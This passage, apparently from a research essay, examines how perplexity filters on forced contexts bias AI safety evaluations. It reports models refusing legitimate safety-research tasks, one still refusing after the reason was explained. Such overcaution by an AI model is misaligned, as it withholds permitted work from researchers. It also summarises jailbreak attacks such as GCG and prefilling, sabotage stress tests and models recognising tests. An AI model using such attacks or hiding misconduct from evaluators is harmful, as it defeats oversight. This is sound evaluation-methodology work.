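A model's average negative log-likelihood on text is the entropy of the text's source plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the source and the model have the same distribution and positive otherwise. For the model's own samples, only the entropy remains. Text from another source therefore gets a better (lower) average score whenever its source's entropy is below the model's by more than the divergence. For example, if the model is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a machine that always prints "heads" has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.51 nats. Its output averages 0.51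 nats per flip, which is better than the 0.67 average for the coin's own sequences.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they had seven models score reasoning about 120 programming problems, including reasoning that each model had written itself (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, appendix). Five of the seven assigned a higher average perplexity to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning. The exceptions were Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.7-Code.

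For those five models, a perplexity limit could discard more of the model's own reasoning than of other models' reasoning. The other models' reasoning may have lower perplexity simply because it is more uniform, which the formula allows, but Panfilov and colleagues didn't isolate that cause. Some of the traces are also reconstructions of closed models' reasoning, which may differ from the originals, and programming problems are only one kind of task. Still, the result shows that low perplexity doesn't prove that a model wrote the text.

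Low perplexity doesn't indicate quality either. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) describes how a model's reasoning about a single problem can vary substantially in both likelihood and quality. The paper evaluates nine open-weight models on the reasoning they are most confident in, and some are confident in flawed reasoning. Keeping only the likeliest examples of a model's work would therefore misrepresent the model.

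### Genuine text that scores as unlikely

A real record can also have a higher perplexity than an imitation. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems and had language models write another 224 in the role of a student. Human experts marked both sets. The researchers then split the passages that had lost points into steps and measured how well an open model, Qwen3-8B, could predict each step from the ones before it.

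Mao and colleagues' main measure is the highest probability that the model gave, just before a step began, to any token that appears in the step. They kept the highest value for each passage, which averaged 0.11 for the students' errors and 0.33 for the errors written by language models. They chose this measure because mathematical text is full of connecting words and formatting, while a few decisive tokens may determine whether a step is predictable. But the highest probability could belong to a common connecting word, so a step can score high even if its mathematics is surprising. The measure is not a likelihood of the whole step, so it isn't directly comparable with a filter's score.

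As a check, they also calculated the ordinary perplexity of the steps under three models of about the same size:

| Scoring model | Students' errors | Language models' errors | Students' errors, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.04 | 16.55 | 260.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.44 | 11.15 | 400.79 |
| InternLM3 8B | 10.62 | 6.48 | 79.64 |

The students' errors were less predictable under all three models, so the gap can't be dismissed as a peculiarity of one scoring model. However, the wording isn't entirely the students' own, because software transcribed their handwritten answers and language models cleaned up the transcriptions.

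The last column shows that perplexity rose sharply when a language model put the students' steps into a standard textbook format while keeping their content, mistakes included. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the students' reasoning, and not just their presentation, is hard to predict. That may be right, but merely removing odd presentation shouldn't have raised perplexity so much. The rewrite probably also introduced something the scoring models rate as unlikely, such as notation or step labels that don't suit a short fragment. An evaluator therefore can't assume that polishing a forced text will make it score as more natural. The repair that reduced detection in Wang and colleagues' experiments was a different one, imitating examples of the tested model's own answers.

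*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the perplexity of ordinary documents under Llama 2 7B and found that fabricated financial texts usually had lower perplexity than genuine ones. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated text has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, was 0.197 for the financial texts and 0.548 and 0.760 for two other datasets. An AUC of 0.5 means that perplexity is useless for telling the two apart. At 0.197, the genuine text was the less likely of the two in about 80% of pairs.

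Neither comparison used forced contexts. A student's mistake is genuine, but the tested model didn't make it, and an evaluator may have good reason not to present it as the model's own. The measurements bear on the narrower assumption that realistic text scores as likely and invented text as unlikely. The filter could discard a transcript adapted from a real incident and keep a synthetic version that a language model wrote in predictable prose.

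### Which model does the scoring

The table of students' errors also shows that perplexity depends on the scoring model. The average perplexity of students' errors would exceed a limit of 20 under Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B but not under InternLM3 8B. The gap between students and language models shrinks from a factor of 5.4 under Qwen3-8B to 1.6 under InternLM3 8B.

The tested model is the obvious choice for scoring a forced context, since the aim is to find out whether that model would have written the text. This may be impossible with a closed model, because an evaluator needs the probabilities of tokens the model didn't generate, and the developer may not provide them. The evaluator can use a smaller open model instead, but the filter then removes text to which that model assigns low probability. The two models' scores will differ most where the tested model has unusual habits, which are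 what an evaluator of authorship would want to capture.

Scoring a model's text under an earlier version of the same model can also mislead. *SAGE* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each of two geometry problems from a base model and from four versions with further training, then scored all of them under the base model. It interprets high perplexity as a sign that a solution path was rare before the training. That is a reasonable way to study what training changed. But if an evaluator scores a trained assistant's text under its base model, a high perplexity may reflect the training and not indicate whether the assistant would write the text now.

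Scores from different models may not use the same unit. Models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a split into more tokens lowers the average surprisal per token. If two models both assign a passage a total surprisal of 90 nats, but one divides it into 60 tokens and the other into 75, the perplexities are 4.5 and 3.3. A perplexity limit of 4 would discard the passage under the first model and keep it under the second, even though both assign it the same probability.

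### Which tokens count

Each chat model is trained on conversations whose turns are separated by markers in a particular layout, called a chat template. If an evaluator scores the forced text as plain text without the template, nothing marks it as the assistant's turn, and the model's predictions will change. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this by placing each reasoning trace in the scoring model's own template, and they scored only the reasoning tokens.

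Counting the markers towards the average lowers the perplexity, because they are almost perfectly predictable. Suppose a forced message has 30 tokens at 1.4 nats each, giving a perplexity of 4.1. Adding 20 marker tokens with a surprisal of zero lowers the perplexity to 2.3, even though the agent's text is the same. The drop is largest for short messages, since the markers make up more of their length.

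Text from other sources can have the opposite effect. An agent's transcript includes output from the programs it ran, and the model could not have predicted some of it. Git, which tracks changes to code, commonly labels each change with 40 characters, each with 16 possible values. If every character is one token and the model can only guess, each has a surprisal of 2.8 nats. Adding one label to 100 tokens of the agent's own text at 0.6 nats each raises the perplexity from 1.8 to 3.4. A filter with a limit of 3 would discard the case because of a random label, so the score should cover only what the model supposedly wrote, with everything else kept as context.

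Evaluators also have to choose which of the agent's own messages to score. Once a transcript contains four acts of sabotage, a fifth is probably much less surprising than the first was. An evaluator who scores only the last forced message may therefore find it natural, because the improbable message came earlier. Scoring the whole transcript includes that earlier message but averages it with the rest. Scoring each message separately would show where the transcript departs from what the model would do.

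The score also depends on the context given to the scoring model. Mao and colleagues define the context of each step as the earlier steps in the same passage, which leaves out the exam question. This omission applies equally to students and language models, so it doesn't favour either, but it probably raises the perplexities.

Even when the full history is included, it may affect the score less than an evaluator expects. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening passages from HellaSwag or replaced them with meaningless filler text, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The endings alone usually determined which one the model preferred, partly because many of the wrong endings were ungrammatical or absurd. Forced texts are usually better written, so the history may matter more for them, but the experiment shows that a likelihood computed after a history can still depend mostly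 on the text itself.

An evaluator can check this by scoring each forced text twice, once after its real history and once after an unrelated one. The difference between the two scores measures how much the text depends on what came before. Macar and colleagues' all-purpose "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would probably score only slightly higher after its real history, while the score for "However, that's speculative" should rise more when the preceding sentence is a speculation.

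## How the threshold is set

Most documented methods for choosing a threshold come from filters on prompts, not forced contexts. Many of these filters follow 2023 work on defences against GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that automatically searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. These strings tend to be gibberish with very high perplexity, so almost any sensible threshold catches them. Setting a threshold for forced contexts is harder because the text is usually readable and the evaluator wants to keep some of the unlikely cases.

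### A fixed cut-off

The simplest rule is to pick a number and discard everything above it. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, tested attacks against a perplexity cut-off of 1,000, which they took from Alon and Kamfonas's 2023 paper on detecting attacks. They scored the whole prompt, including the added string, and counted an attack as successful if any of eight strings worked. Across 13 models, the filter reduced GCG's average success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%. The rate for strings that resembled the opening of a helpful answer fell only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

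Strings of random characters also passed the filter, and their success rate fell only from 54.4% to 52.7%. Such strings had a perplexity of about 871 on their own, so they fall below a limit of 1,000. The cut-off also depends on the scoring model. Those results used Llama 3.2 1B, but with GPT-2 as the scorer, GCG still succeeded 13.9% of the time.

An evaluator can't reuse a perplexity limit from a prompt filter. Text that a model wrote itself can have an average perplexity below 2, as in the training data for P$^2$-DPO, so a limit of 1,000 would discard almost no forced contexts. The limit of 5 that Chen and colleagues used for rewritten agent steps is closer to the right scale, but they chose it for training on particular tasks.

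A fixed cut-off is easy to apply and describe, but how much good text it discards is unknown until measured. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, reports Alon and Kamfonas's finding that perplexity alone can flag many ordinary prompts. The survey also describes tuning a threshold on labelled examples to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. To do this with forced contexts, an evaluator would first have to label each one natural or unnatural, which is the judgement the filter is meant to make.

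### The highest score in a reference set

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests in ordinary prose. Every AdvBench prompt therefore passes. They set a second threshold at the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the collection. Both versions of the filter caught all the optimised attack prompts. The researchers warned that such a filter may also flag harmless prompts, and measured how many instructions from a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval, passed.

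Other papers have used close variants. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) reports AdvBench perplexities from about 5.6 to about 320 and sets its limit slightly higher, at 350. Most of its GCG-based prompts scored above 6,000, so the exact margin didn't matter. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) uses the lowest threshold that removed none of its original samples.

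The strictness of this rule depends on the size of the reference set. Suppose a new text comes from the same source as $n$ reference texts. Each of the $n+1$ texts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the limit with probability $1/(n+1)$. A limit based on 20 texts discards nearly 5% of new texts from that source, while one based on 520 discards about 0.2%. Because the highest-scoring reference text alone sets the limit, one garbled reference text can raise it enough to make the filter useless.

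### A percentile of a reference set

A percentile threshold depends less on one extreme text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes a filter based on the opening messages of 5,000 harmless English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. For each target model, the researchers computed each message's perplexity and set the threshold at the 90th percentile, the value that 90% of the messages don't exceed. *AutoDAN* (2023) applies the same rule to more than 20,000 user prompts from ShareGPT, another collection of conversations.

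| Scoring model | Reference set | Perplexity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | LMSYS | 245 |
| Llama 3 70B | LMSYS | 304 |
| Llama 3 8B | LMSYS | 378 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LMSYS | 536 |
| Vicuna 13B | ShareGPT | 884 |

Each threshold discards 10% of its reference prompts, yet the highest is 3.6 times the lowest. Liu and colleagues' fixed limit of 350 would discard more than 10% of the LMSYS messages under Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and less than 10% under the other two models. A percentile threshold, unlike a fixed one, discards the same share of ordinary text when the scoring model changes.

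For some filters, the same rule is stated as a false-positive rate, the share of good texts wrongly flagged. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter for emails that an AI assistant retrieves, whose threshold is set to give a chosen false-positive rate on a set of harmless emails. A rate of 1% corresponds to the 99th percentile.

### A fixed share of the test set

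An evaluator can also do without a reference set and remove the highest-scoring part of the test set itself. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, did this with attack prompts from four methods, all aimed at Llama 3.1 8B. They pooled the prompts, whether or not the attacks had worked, and scored them with Qwen2.5 7B. They then removed the 10% with the highest perplexity and, as a stricter variant, the top 20%. These are the numbers of prompts that remained:

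| Attack method | After removing 10% | After removing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 424 | 213 |
| AutoDAN | 1,040 | 1,038 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1,040 | 1,038 |
| RefDiv | 1,040 | 1,039 |

(RefDiv is the team's own method. The AutoDAN in this table is a different attack from the one in the 2023 paper above, despite the name.)

The paper doesn't give the size of the pool, but it appears to be 1,040 prompts per method, or 4,160 in total. The second column adds up to 3,328, which is exactly 80% of 4,160. The first column adds up to 3,544, but 90% would be 3,744. A GCG count of 624 instead of 424 would make up the difference, so 424 may be a mistake, but the paper also uses 424 to calculate GCG's success rate. The 10% result is therefore uncertain.

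If the pool size is right, the stricter filter removed 832 prompts, 827 of them from GCG. GCG lost about 80% of its prompts and shrank from a quarter of the pool to 6%, while the other three methods lost five prompts in total. A defender would want a filter against gibberish to do this. But an evaluator who pools forced contexts from several scenarios could lose most of one scenario in the same way, while correctly reporting that the filter removed 20% of the cases.

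Whether the filter keeps a context also depends on the other contexts in the pool. The 20% rule removed five prompts from the other three methods, but it would have removed 624 if the GCG prompts had not been in the pool. Adding badly written contexts to an evaluation can therefore stop the filter from discarding others. Because the share is fixed, the rule removes 20% of the cases even if all of them are natural.

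### What calibration guarantees

Evaluators can calibrate the threshold using a reference set. If they set it at the 99th percentile of a large set, the filter will discard about 1% of new texts from the same source. This rate is guaranteed only for the source as a whole, and the rate for rare situations within it may be very different.

To see why, let $w_s$ be the share of the reference set that comes from situation $s$, and $a_s$ the share of those texts that the filter discards. The overall loss rate $\alpha$ is the weighted sum of the individual rates:

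$$\alpha = \sum_s w_s\, a_s \quad\text{so}\quad a_s \le \min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{w_s}\right)$$

With an overall loss of 1%, the filter can discard up to a quarter of the texts from a situation that makes up 4% of the reference set. If the situation makes up 1% or less, the filter can discard all of them without breaking the guarantee. The half-finished sabotage in the earlier example arises in one task out of 100,000, so a reference set of 5,000 ordinary tasks would probably not contain it.

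A forced context usually comes from a different source than the reference set, and then even this weak limit doesn't apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator samples a model's ordinary work and finds an average surprisal of 0.80 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between texts. The stress-test contexts average 1.30 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile of the ordinary work is:

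$$t = 0.80 + 2.33 \times 0.20 \approx 1.27$$

This corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.5. The threshold is slightly below the average stress-test score, so the filter discards more than half of those contexts. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, the loss is:

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - 1.30}{0.30}\right) \approx 1 - \Phi(-0.12) \approx 55\%$$

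The filter therefore discards 1% of the model's ordinary work and about 55% of the stress test. Other percentiles give the following results:

| Percentile of ordinary work | Threshold (nats per token) | Ordinary work discarded | Stress-test contexts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 1.06 | 10% | 79% |
| 95th | 1.13 | 5% | 72% |
| 99th | 1.27 | 1% | 55% |
| 99.9th | 1.42 | 0.1% | 35% |

Even a filter that passes 99.9% of ordinary work removes about a third of the stress test. The evaluator would have to raise the threshold to 2.00 nats, a perplexity of about 7.4, to lose only 1% of the test. Under the same assumptions, only about one ordinary text in a billion would score that high. Real scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that far from the mean, but the filter would still remove almost no ordinary work.

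Discarding 55% of the stress-test contexts isn't necessarily a mistake, since clumsy wording may explain some of the high scores. But the evaluator computed the percentile without looking at any of those contexts, so it would be the same even if none of them were clumsily worded.

Calibrating the threshold on good text also doesn't measure how much bad text the filter will catch. Most of the models in Panfilov and colleagues' test gave other models' reasoning a lower perplexity than their own. For such a model, a threshold that passes 99% of its own reasoning could also pass nearly all of the other models' reasoning.

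### Better thresholds and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to take the reference set from the scenario being evaluated. The evaluator then compares a forced act of sabotage with the text the model writes when it sabotages something on its own. But if the situation arises in one task out of 100,000, collecting 100 natural examples takes about ten million tasks.

An easier version forces the start of the scenario, lets the model write the next step many times, and uses those steps as the reference set. This shows how predictable the model's own text is in that setting, with its particular tools and vocabulary. But the starting point is still artificial, and the samples contain only what the model chooses to do there. If the model refuses to continue every time, the reference set contains only refusals, and a forced step that continues the sabotage may again look too unlikely.

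Setting the threshold from the stress-test contexts themselves avoids that problem, but it amounts to discarding a fixed share of one scenario's contexts. Badly written contexts can also raise the threshold that is supposed to exclude them.

Evaluators can instead set separate thresholds for different types of scenario. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* supports this idea by warning that one threshold may not suit prompts on different topics. In the invented example, ordinary work could have a limit of 1.27 nats and sabotage one of 2.00. Each type then needs its own reference set, and small sets give unreliable percentiles. When an evaluator aims to discard a share $\alpha$ of texts using $n$ reference texts, the actual share varies from one reference set to another by roughly:

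$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

For a target of 1%, the sampling variation is 0.14 percentage points with 5,000 reference texts. If the evaluator divides those texts equally among 50 types, each type has 100 texts and the variation grows to about 1 point, as large as the target. Broad types need less data but can hide rare situations, as a single reference set does. An evaluator can also keep redefining the types until a favoured context passes.

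Another approach is to list important cases that must survive, such as edited transcripts of real incidents, and set the threshold high enough to keep them all. Jain and colleagues did something similar when they based their limit on the AdvBench requests they wanted the filter to let through. This is the highest-score rule applied to important cases, so the same arithmetic holds. If ten protected cases are typical of the stress test, the filter will discard on average about one in eleven of the other stress-test contexts, instead of 55%.

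This only protects cases that resemble the ones on the list, and the evaluator may not know about others. The highest-scoring protected case also strongly influences the threshold. If that case scores high because of a stray tag or a clumsy phrase, the evaluator should repair it before setting the threshold. If it still scores high, the evaluator may have to either drop the case or accept a filter that removes very little.

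Finally, an evaluator can fix the threshold before seeing any results. Otherwise they could easily try several and choose the one that gives the failure rate they like best, perhaps without intending to mislead. A partial alternative is to check whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), which tests whether defences can stop a model from writing the word "purple", the researchers set their perplexity limit at the highest value on the test distribution. They reported that, in hindsight, every other quantile led to the same qualitative conclusion. If the conclusions had differed, the check would not have settled which threshold to use.

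A threshold fixed early can still be a poor one. In the invented example, a limit of 1.27 nats discards 55% of the stress test whether the evaluator chose it before or after seeing the results. A strict commitment can make things worse, because the evaluator may discover the loss only when it is too late to change the rule.

The evaluator can score the contexts before running the test, since scoring doesn't require the model to continue from them. The evaluator can then count how many contexts each candidate threshold would remove from each scenario, and read some of them, before anyone knows which ones lead to failures. If a threshold removes half of a scenario's contexts, the evaluator can revise it and commit to the new one before the test. Most of the extra work is reading the discarded contexts and deciding whether the wording or the situation made them unlikely.

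## Which situations are removed and how the measured failure rate changes

A likelihood filter can discard a well-written context just because the tested model almost never does what the context describes. Evaluators force contexts largely to reach such rare situations, so the filter can remove the cases they set out to test.

### Why important contexts score as unlikely

Safety training makes models less likely to write misaligned text. Anthropic, for example, has reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its earlier blackmail tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a few attempts, but human reviewers judged all those they sampled to be false alarms.

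A model that sabotages less often gives less total probability to text in which it sabotages. Nobody seems to have measured how much training changes the likelihood of particular texts, but an example with invented numbers shows how the change could affect a filter. Suppose the filter discards forced messages with a perplexity above 5. A 20-token message that averages 1.4 nats per token has a perplexity of 4.1, so it passes. If further training makes the message 100 times less likely, that adds 4.6 nats in total, or 0.23 per token, which raises the perplexity to 5.1, and the filter discards the message. A 200-token message with the same starting average would still pass, because the extra 4.6 nats would add only 0.023 per token.

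The filter may therefore remove more misconduct from the test as training improves. Training could make the first step of sabotage rarer without changing what follows it. For example, a model might start to sabotage in one task out of 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, but still continue 30% of the time once it has started. The developer would want to know about that 30% rate, but the filter discards the contexts that would reveal it.

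Making the contexts more realistic may not keep them from being discarded. Souly and colleagues tested whether models could tell their simulations from records of real coding work at the UK AI Security Institute. When the simulation ran ordinary tasks, the best model picked out the simulated record in only 62% of pairs, and most models did worse than chance. Models recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests much more reliably, even though these ran in the same simulation, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject.

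These are judgements by models, not likelihood scores, but they help to separate faults in the simulation from the subject of the test. An evaluator can repair the faults, but changing the subject would mean testing something else. Using real records doesn't guarantee predictable contexts either, since students' genuine errors scored as less predictable than imitated ones.

### A different test for every model

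Each model assigns its own probabilities, so a likelihood filter gives each model its own test set. Suppose models A and B start with the same 500 mild contexts and 500 severe ones. Model B has had more safety training and would rarely write anything like the severe contexts, so the filter removes 450 of them for B and none for A. Suppose also that the 50 severe contexts left for B are typical of all 500.

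| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in mild contexts | 2% | 4% |
| Failure rate in severe contexts | 20% | 30% |
| Failure rate in all 1,000 contexts | 11% | 17% |
| Severe contexts kept | 500 | 50 |
| Failure rate after filtering | 11% | 6.4% |

Model B fails more often in both kinds of context, but it looks much safer in the filtered results because the filter removed most of the hard cases from its test.

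The evaluator could instead compare the models only on contexts kept for both. On those 550 contexts, A fails 3.6% of the time and B fails 6.4%, so the ranking is correct again. But this shared set excludes 90% of the severe contexts, and adding another model can shrink it further. Wang and colleagues selected their preference questions separately for each model, and they warn against comparing the models directly.

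*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language medical safety benchmark, checks for a related bias. Models from five families screened its questions, which could inflate those families' safety scores. The paper compares 15 models from these families with three outside models (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2) on 2,345 questions. If the bias were systematic, all five families should score higher than the outside models. An evaluator could adapt this design by filtering forced contexts with one model's likelihoods, running several models on the remaining contexts, and checking whether the filtering model's failure rate falls more than the others'.

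### Rare for the model, common in use

The tested model's history may often contain text that the model would rarely write, because people and other programs can also add to it.

A model may have to continue from text it did not write. A user or developer can edit its earlier turns, and a service can hand a conversation from one model to another, for example after an update. An attacker can write the opening of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Wang and colleagues cite research that found this weakness in many leading models. Developers may also edit, replace or resample a model's outputs as part of AI control, which aims to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy.

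Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of conversations whose history contains such outside text. The frequency of a context in use then has two parts:

$$P(c) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{self}}(c) + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{other}}(c)$$

Here $P_{\text{self}}(c)$ is how often the context arises when the model writes all of its own turns, and $P_{\text{other}}(c)$ is how often it arises in the remaining conversations. A likelihood score can provide information only about $P_{\text{self}}(c)$.

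For example, suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains outside text, and 1% of those contain a half-finished harmful answer. The context then arises in one conversation in 100,000. If the model would write such an answer by itself only once in a billion conversations, outside text makes the context 10,000 times as common as it would be from the model alone. Ten million conversations would include about 100 cases. These numbers are invented, and I found no published figures on how often people edit histories, pass them between models or attack them.

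In these cases, the forced text comes from outside the model rather than replacing something the model would have written. The model will also face outside text in deployment, and any suspicion it shows is part of its normal behaviour there. An evaluator who discards such a context because it is off-policy removes a realistic test.

The frequency of a context can also change over time. Souly and colleagues note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. The frequency of such contexts, if estimated from current use, would therefore be near zero, but they could become common if companies start giving models that work.

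### How much the failure rate changes

The effect of a filter on the measured failure rate depends on how many contexts it removes and how differently the model behaves in them. Let $r$ be the share of contexts that the filter removes, $F_K$ the failure rate among the kept contexts and $F_R$ the failure rate among the removed ones. The failure rate in the full set is the weighted average:

$$F_{\text{all}} = (1-r)F_K + rF_R$$

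An evaluator who reports only the kept contexts reports $F_K$. Subtracting the full rate gives the bias:

$$F_K - F_{\text{all}} = r\,(F_K - F_R)$$

In another invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 forced contexts. The filter keeps 900, in which the model fails 9 times, and removes 100, in which it would have failed 30 times.

| | Contexts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
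| Removed | 100 | 30 | 30.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% |

The filter removes 10% of the contexts but 77% of the failures, which lowers the measured failure rate from 3.9% to 1.0%. The formula gives the same difference, since 10% × (1.0% − 30.0%) is −2.9 percentage points.

Testing more contexts of the same kinds wouldn't correct this bias. With 9 failures in 900 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.9%, which already excludes the full-set rate of 3.9%. A larger test would narrow the interval around 1.0%, because the interval measures only the uncertainty due to chance among the kept contexts.

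If the evaluator never runs the 100 removed contexts, the number of failures among them could be anything from 0 to 100. The full set would then contain between 9 and 109 failures, so its failure rate lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. In general:

$$(1-r)F_K \;\le\; F_{\text{all}} \;\le\; (1-r)F_K + r$$

The width of this range is always $r$, the share removed. Even if the model never fails in the kept contexts, an evaluator who discards 10% of the set can't rule out a failure rate of 10% on the full set. In the earlier threshold example, where 55% of the contexts were removed, the range would be 55 percentage points wide.

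When the model rarely fails in the kept contexts, filtering can make it look much safer than it is, but only slightly less safe. In this example, the filtered rate of 1.0% can be at most 0.1 percentage points too high, but up to 9.9 points too low.

Running even a few of the removed contexts narrows the range considerably. If the evaluator picks 20 of the 100 at random and the model fails in 6, the estimate for the full set is again 3.9%, with a sampling error of roughly two percentage points either way because the sample is small.

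### When filtering raises the rate

Filtering can also raise the reported failure rate. Suppose the model fails in 5% of the 900 kept contexts and in none of the 100 removed ones. The full set then has 45 failures in 1,000 contexts, a rate of 4.5%, while the reported rate after filtering is 5.0%.

The increase could correct an underestimate. The model may have behaved well in the removed contexts only because it noticed that someone else had written its history. If it would have failed 5% of the time in genuine versions of those situations, the correct failure rate for the full set is 5.0%, not 4.5%.

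But the filtered rate is right in that case only because the model's genuine failure rate in the removed situations happens to match its rate in the kept ones. Reporting $F_K$ for the full set assumes this match. If the model would have failed in 30% of the removed situations, the correct rate would be 7.5%, and filtering would raise the estimate only from 4.5% to 5.0%.

Let $G_R$ be how often the model would fail if the removed situations arose genuinely, and assume the kept contexts need no correction. The unfiltered estimate is then wrong by $r(F_R - G_R)$ and the filtered one by $r(F_K - G_R)$. Filtering makes the estimate more accurate if $G_R$ is closer to $F_K$ than to $F_R$. In the first example, where the measured failure rate is 1% in kept contexts and 30% in removed ones, filtering helps only if $G_R$ is below 15.5%. In the second, where the rates are 5% and 0%, it helps only if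 $G_R$ is above 2.5%. An evaluator can't learn $G_R$ from likelihood scores.

The preference experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of whether noticing a prefill goes with better behaviour. Their rounded results for Claude Opus 4.5, when the inserted text argued against its usual preference, imply roughly these rates:

| Place of insertion | Turned away, among "not me" answers | Turned away, among "me" answers |
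|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 68% | 38% |
| Start of the answer | 20% | 18% |
| Earlier turn | 56% | 31% |

When the prefilled text was in the model's reasoning or earlier turns, the model was much more likely to depart from it if it later denied writing it. When the text was at the start of an answer, denying authorship made almost no difference. The larger gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers asked about authorship only after the model had continued. A model that had just contradicted the earlier text could see the contradiction and might have taken it as a sign that it hadn't written the text. The questions were also about harmless preferences, so the results don't show whether noticing a prefill would make a model stop sabotaging.

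Good behaviour in an unlikely context can also be genuine. In the simulations by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests from the team, so the artificial setting may not explain the refusals. One request was to help format the descriptions of the test scenarios, and the other was to alter transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to the second request after the researcher explained why the work was important, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused. These two anecdotes show that such refusals also happen outside tests, though they can't establish a rate.

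### The search for a direct measurement

To measure the bias directly, an evaluator would run a model on a full set of forced contexts, compute each context's probability under that model, and compare the failure rates with and without the filter. One further search found no such study, although the experiment would be fairly easy with an open-weight model. The evaluator would also need several wordings of each situation, some likely and some unlikely, to tell whether filtering corrects the failure rate or distorts it.

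Souly and colleagues observed a different selection effect in a safety evaluation. In their simulations, an evaluator model plays the user and the software tools. The evaluator can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and it often does so after the tested model refuses or mentions that it may be in a test. One scenario can therefore produce several branches. If the tested model mentions a test in the first of two branches but not in the second, the measured rate of such mentions is 0% when the researchers count only the last branch, 50% when they average the branches, and 100% when they count a mention in any branch.

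The researchers generally found less awareness of testing when they counted only the last branch. The bias formula predicts this when the discarded cases have a higher rate than the kept ones. However, the evaluator model dropped branches because of how the tested model had reacted, whereas a likelihood filter removes contexts before the tested model continues from them. The result confirms that selecting cases can change a reported safety number, but it can't show how much, or in which direction, a likelihood filter would change it.

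### The error depends on the target

The 1,000-context example describes a failure rate in a test set. How much the lost contexts matter for the natural failure rate depends on how often they arise in use. Let $q$ be the total probability in use of all the contexts that the filter would remove. An evaluator who leaves them out of the sum misses

$$\sum_{c \in R} P(c)\,f(c) \;\le\; q$$

where $R$ is the set of removed contexts. Because no context can fail more than 100% of the time, the error is at most $q$. The total variation bound from Razeghi, which was nearly useless for comparing forced text with a model's own, is informative here. The distance between all contexts in use and the kept ones is exactly $q$, so if $q$ is small, the two natural failure rates must be close.

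The share of the test set that was removed can't be used in place of $q$. In the example, the filter removed 10% of the test set, but the removed situations might make up only a millionth of normal use. The estimate of the natural rate would then be wrong by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

If the removed contexts occur in one in a million conversations, a billion conversations will include 1,000 of them, and a failure rate of 30% would produce 300 failures. If all other conversations together produce 100 failures, an evaluator who ignores the removed contexts will predict only those 100, when there will be 400.

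The bound is also less reassuring for a filter calibrated on ordinary work. A threshold at the 99th percentile removes 1% of that work by design. If the reference set represents normal use, $q$ is therefore about 1%, and the estimate of the natural failure rate could be off by up to one percentage point. For a model that fails once in 100,000 tasks, an error of that size would be 1,000 times the failure rate itself.

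The error in a conditional failure rate depends on the share of the situation's own contexts that the filter removes, which may be most or all of them. The frequency of the situation in normal use no longer limits it. Suppose that the 100 removed contexts, which include 30 failures, all concern half-finished sabotage, and that the kept set contains 20 more contexts of this kind with 2 failures. The model fails in 32 of the 120 sabotage contexts (27%) before filtering and in 2 of 20 (10%) after it. The error is nearly 17 percentage points, compared with 2.9 points for the test set as a whole.

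Discarding a single context can greatly lower the highest failure rate an evaluation finds. If one context out of 1,000 makes the model fail 90% of the time and no other exceeds 5%, removing that context lowers the highest rate from 90% to 5% or less. The average over the test set falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, so comparing averages would hardly reveal the removal.

### What statisticians do about trimming

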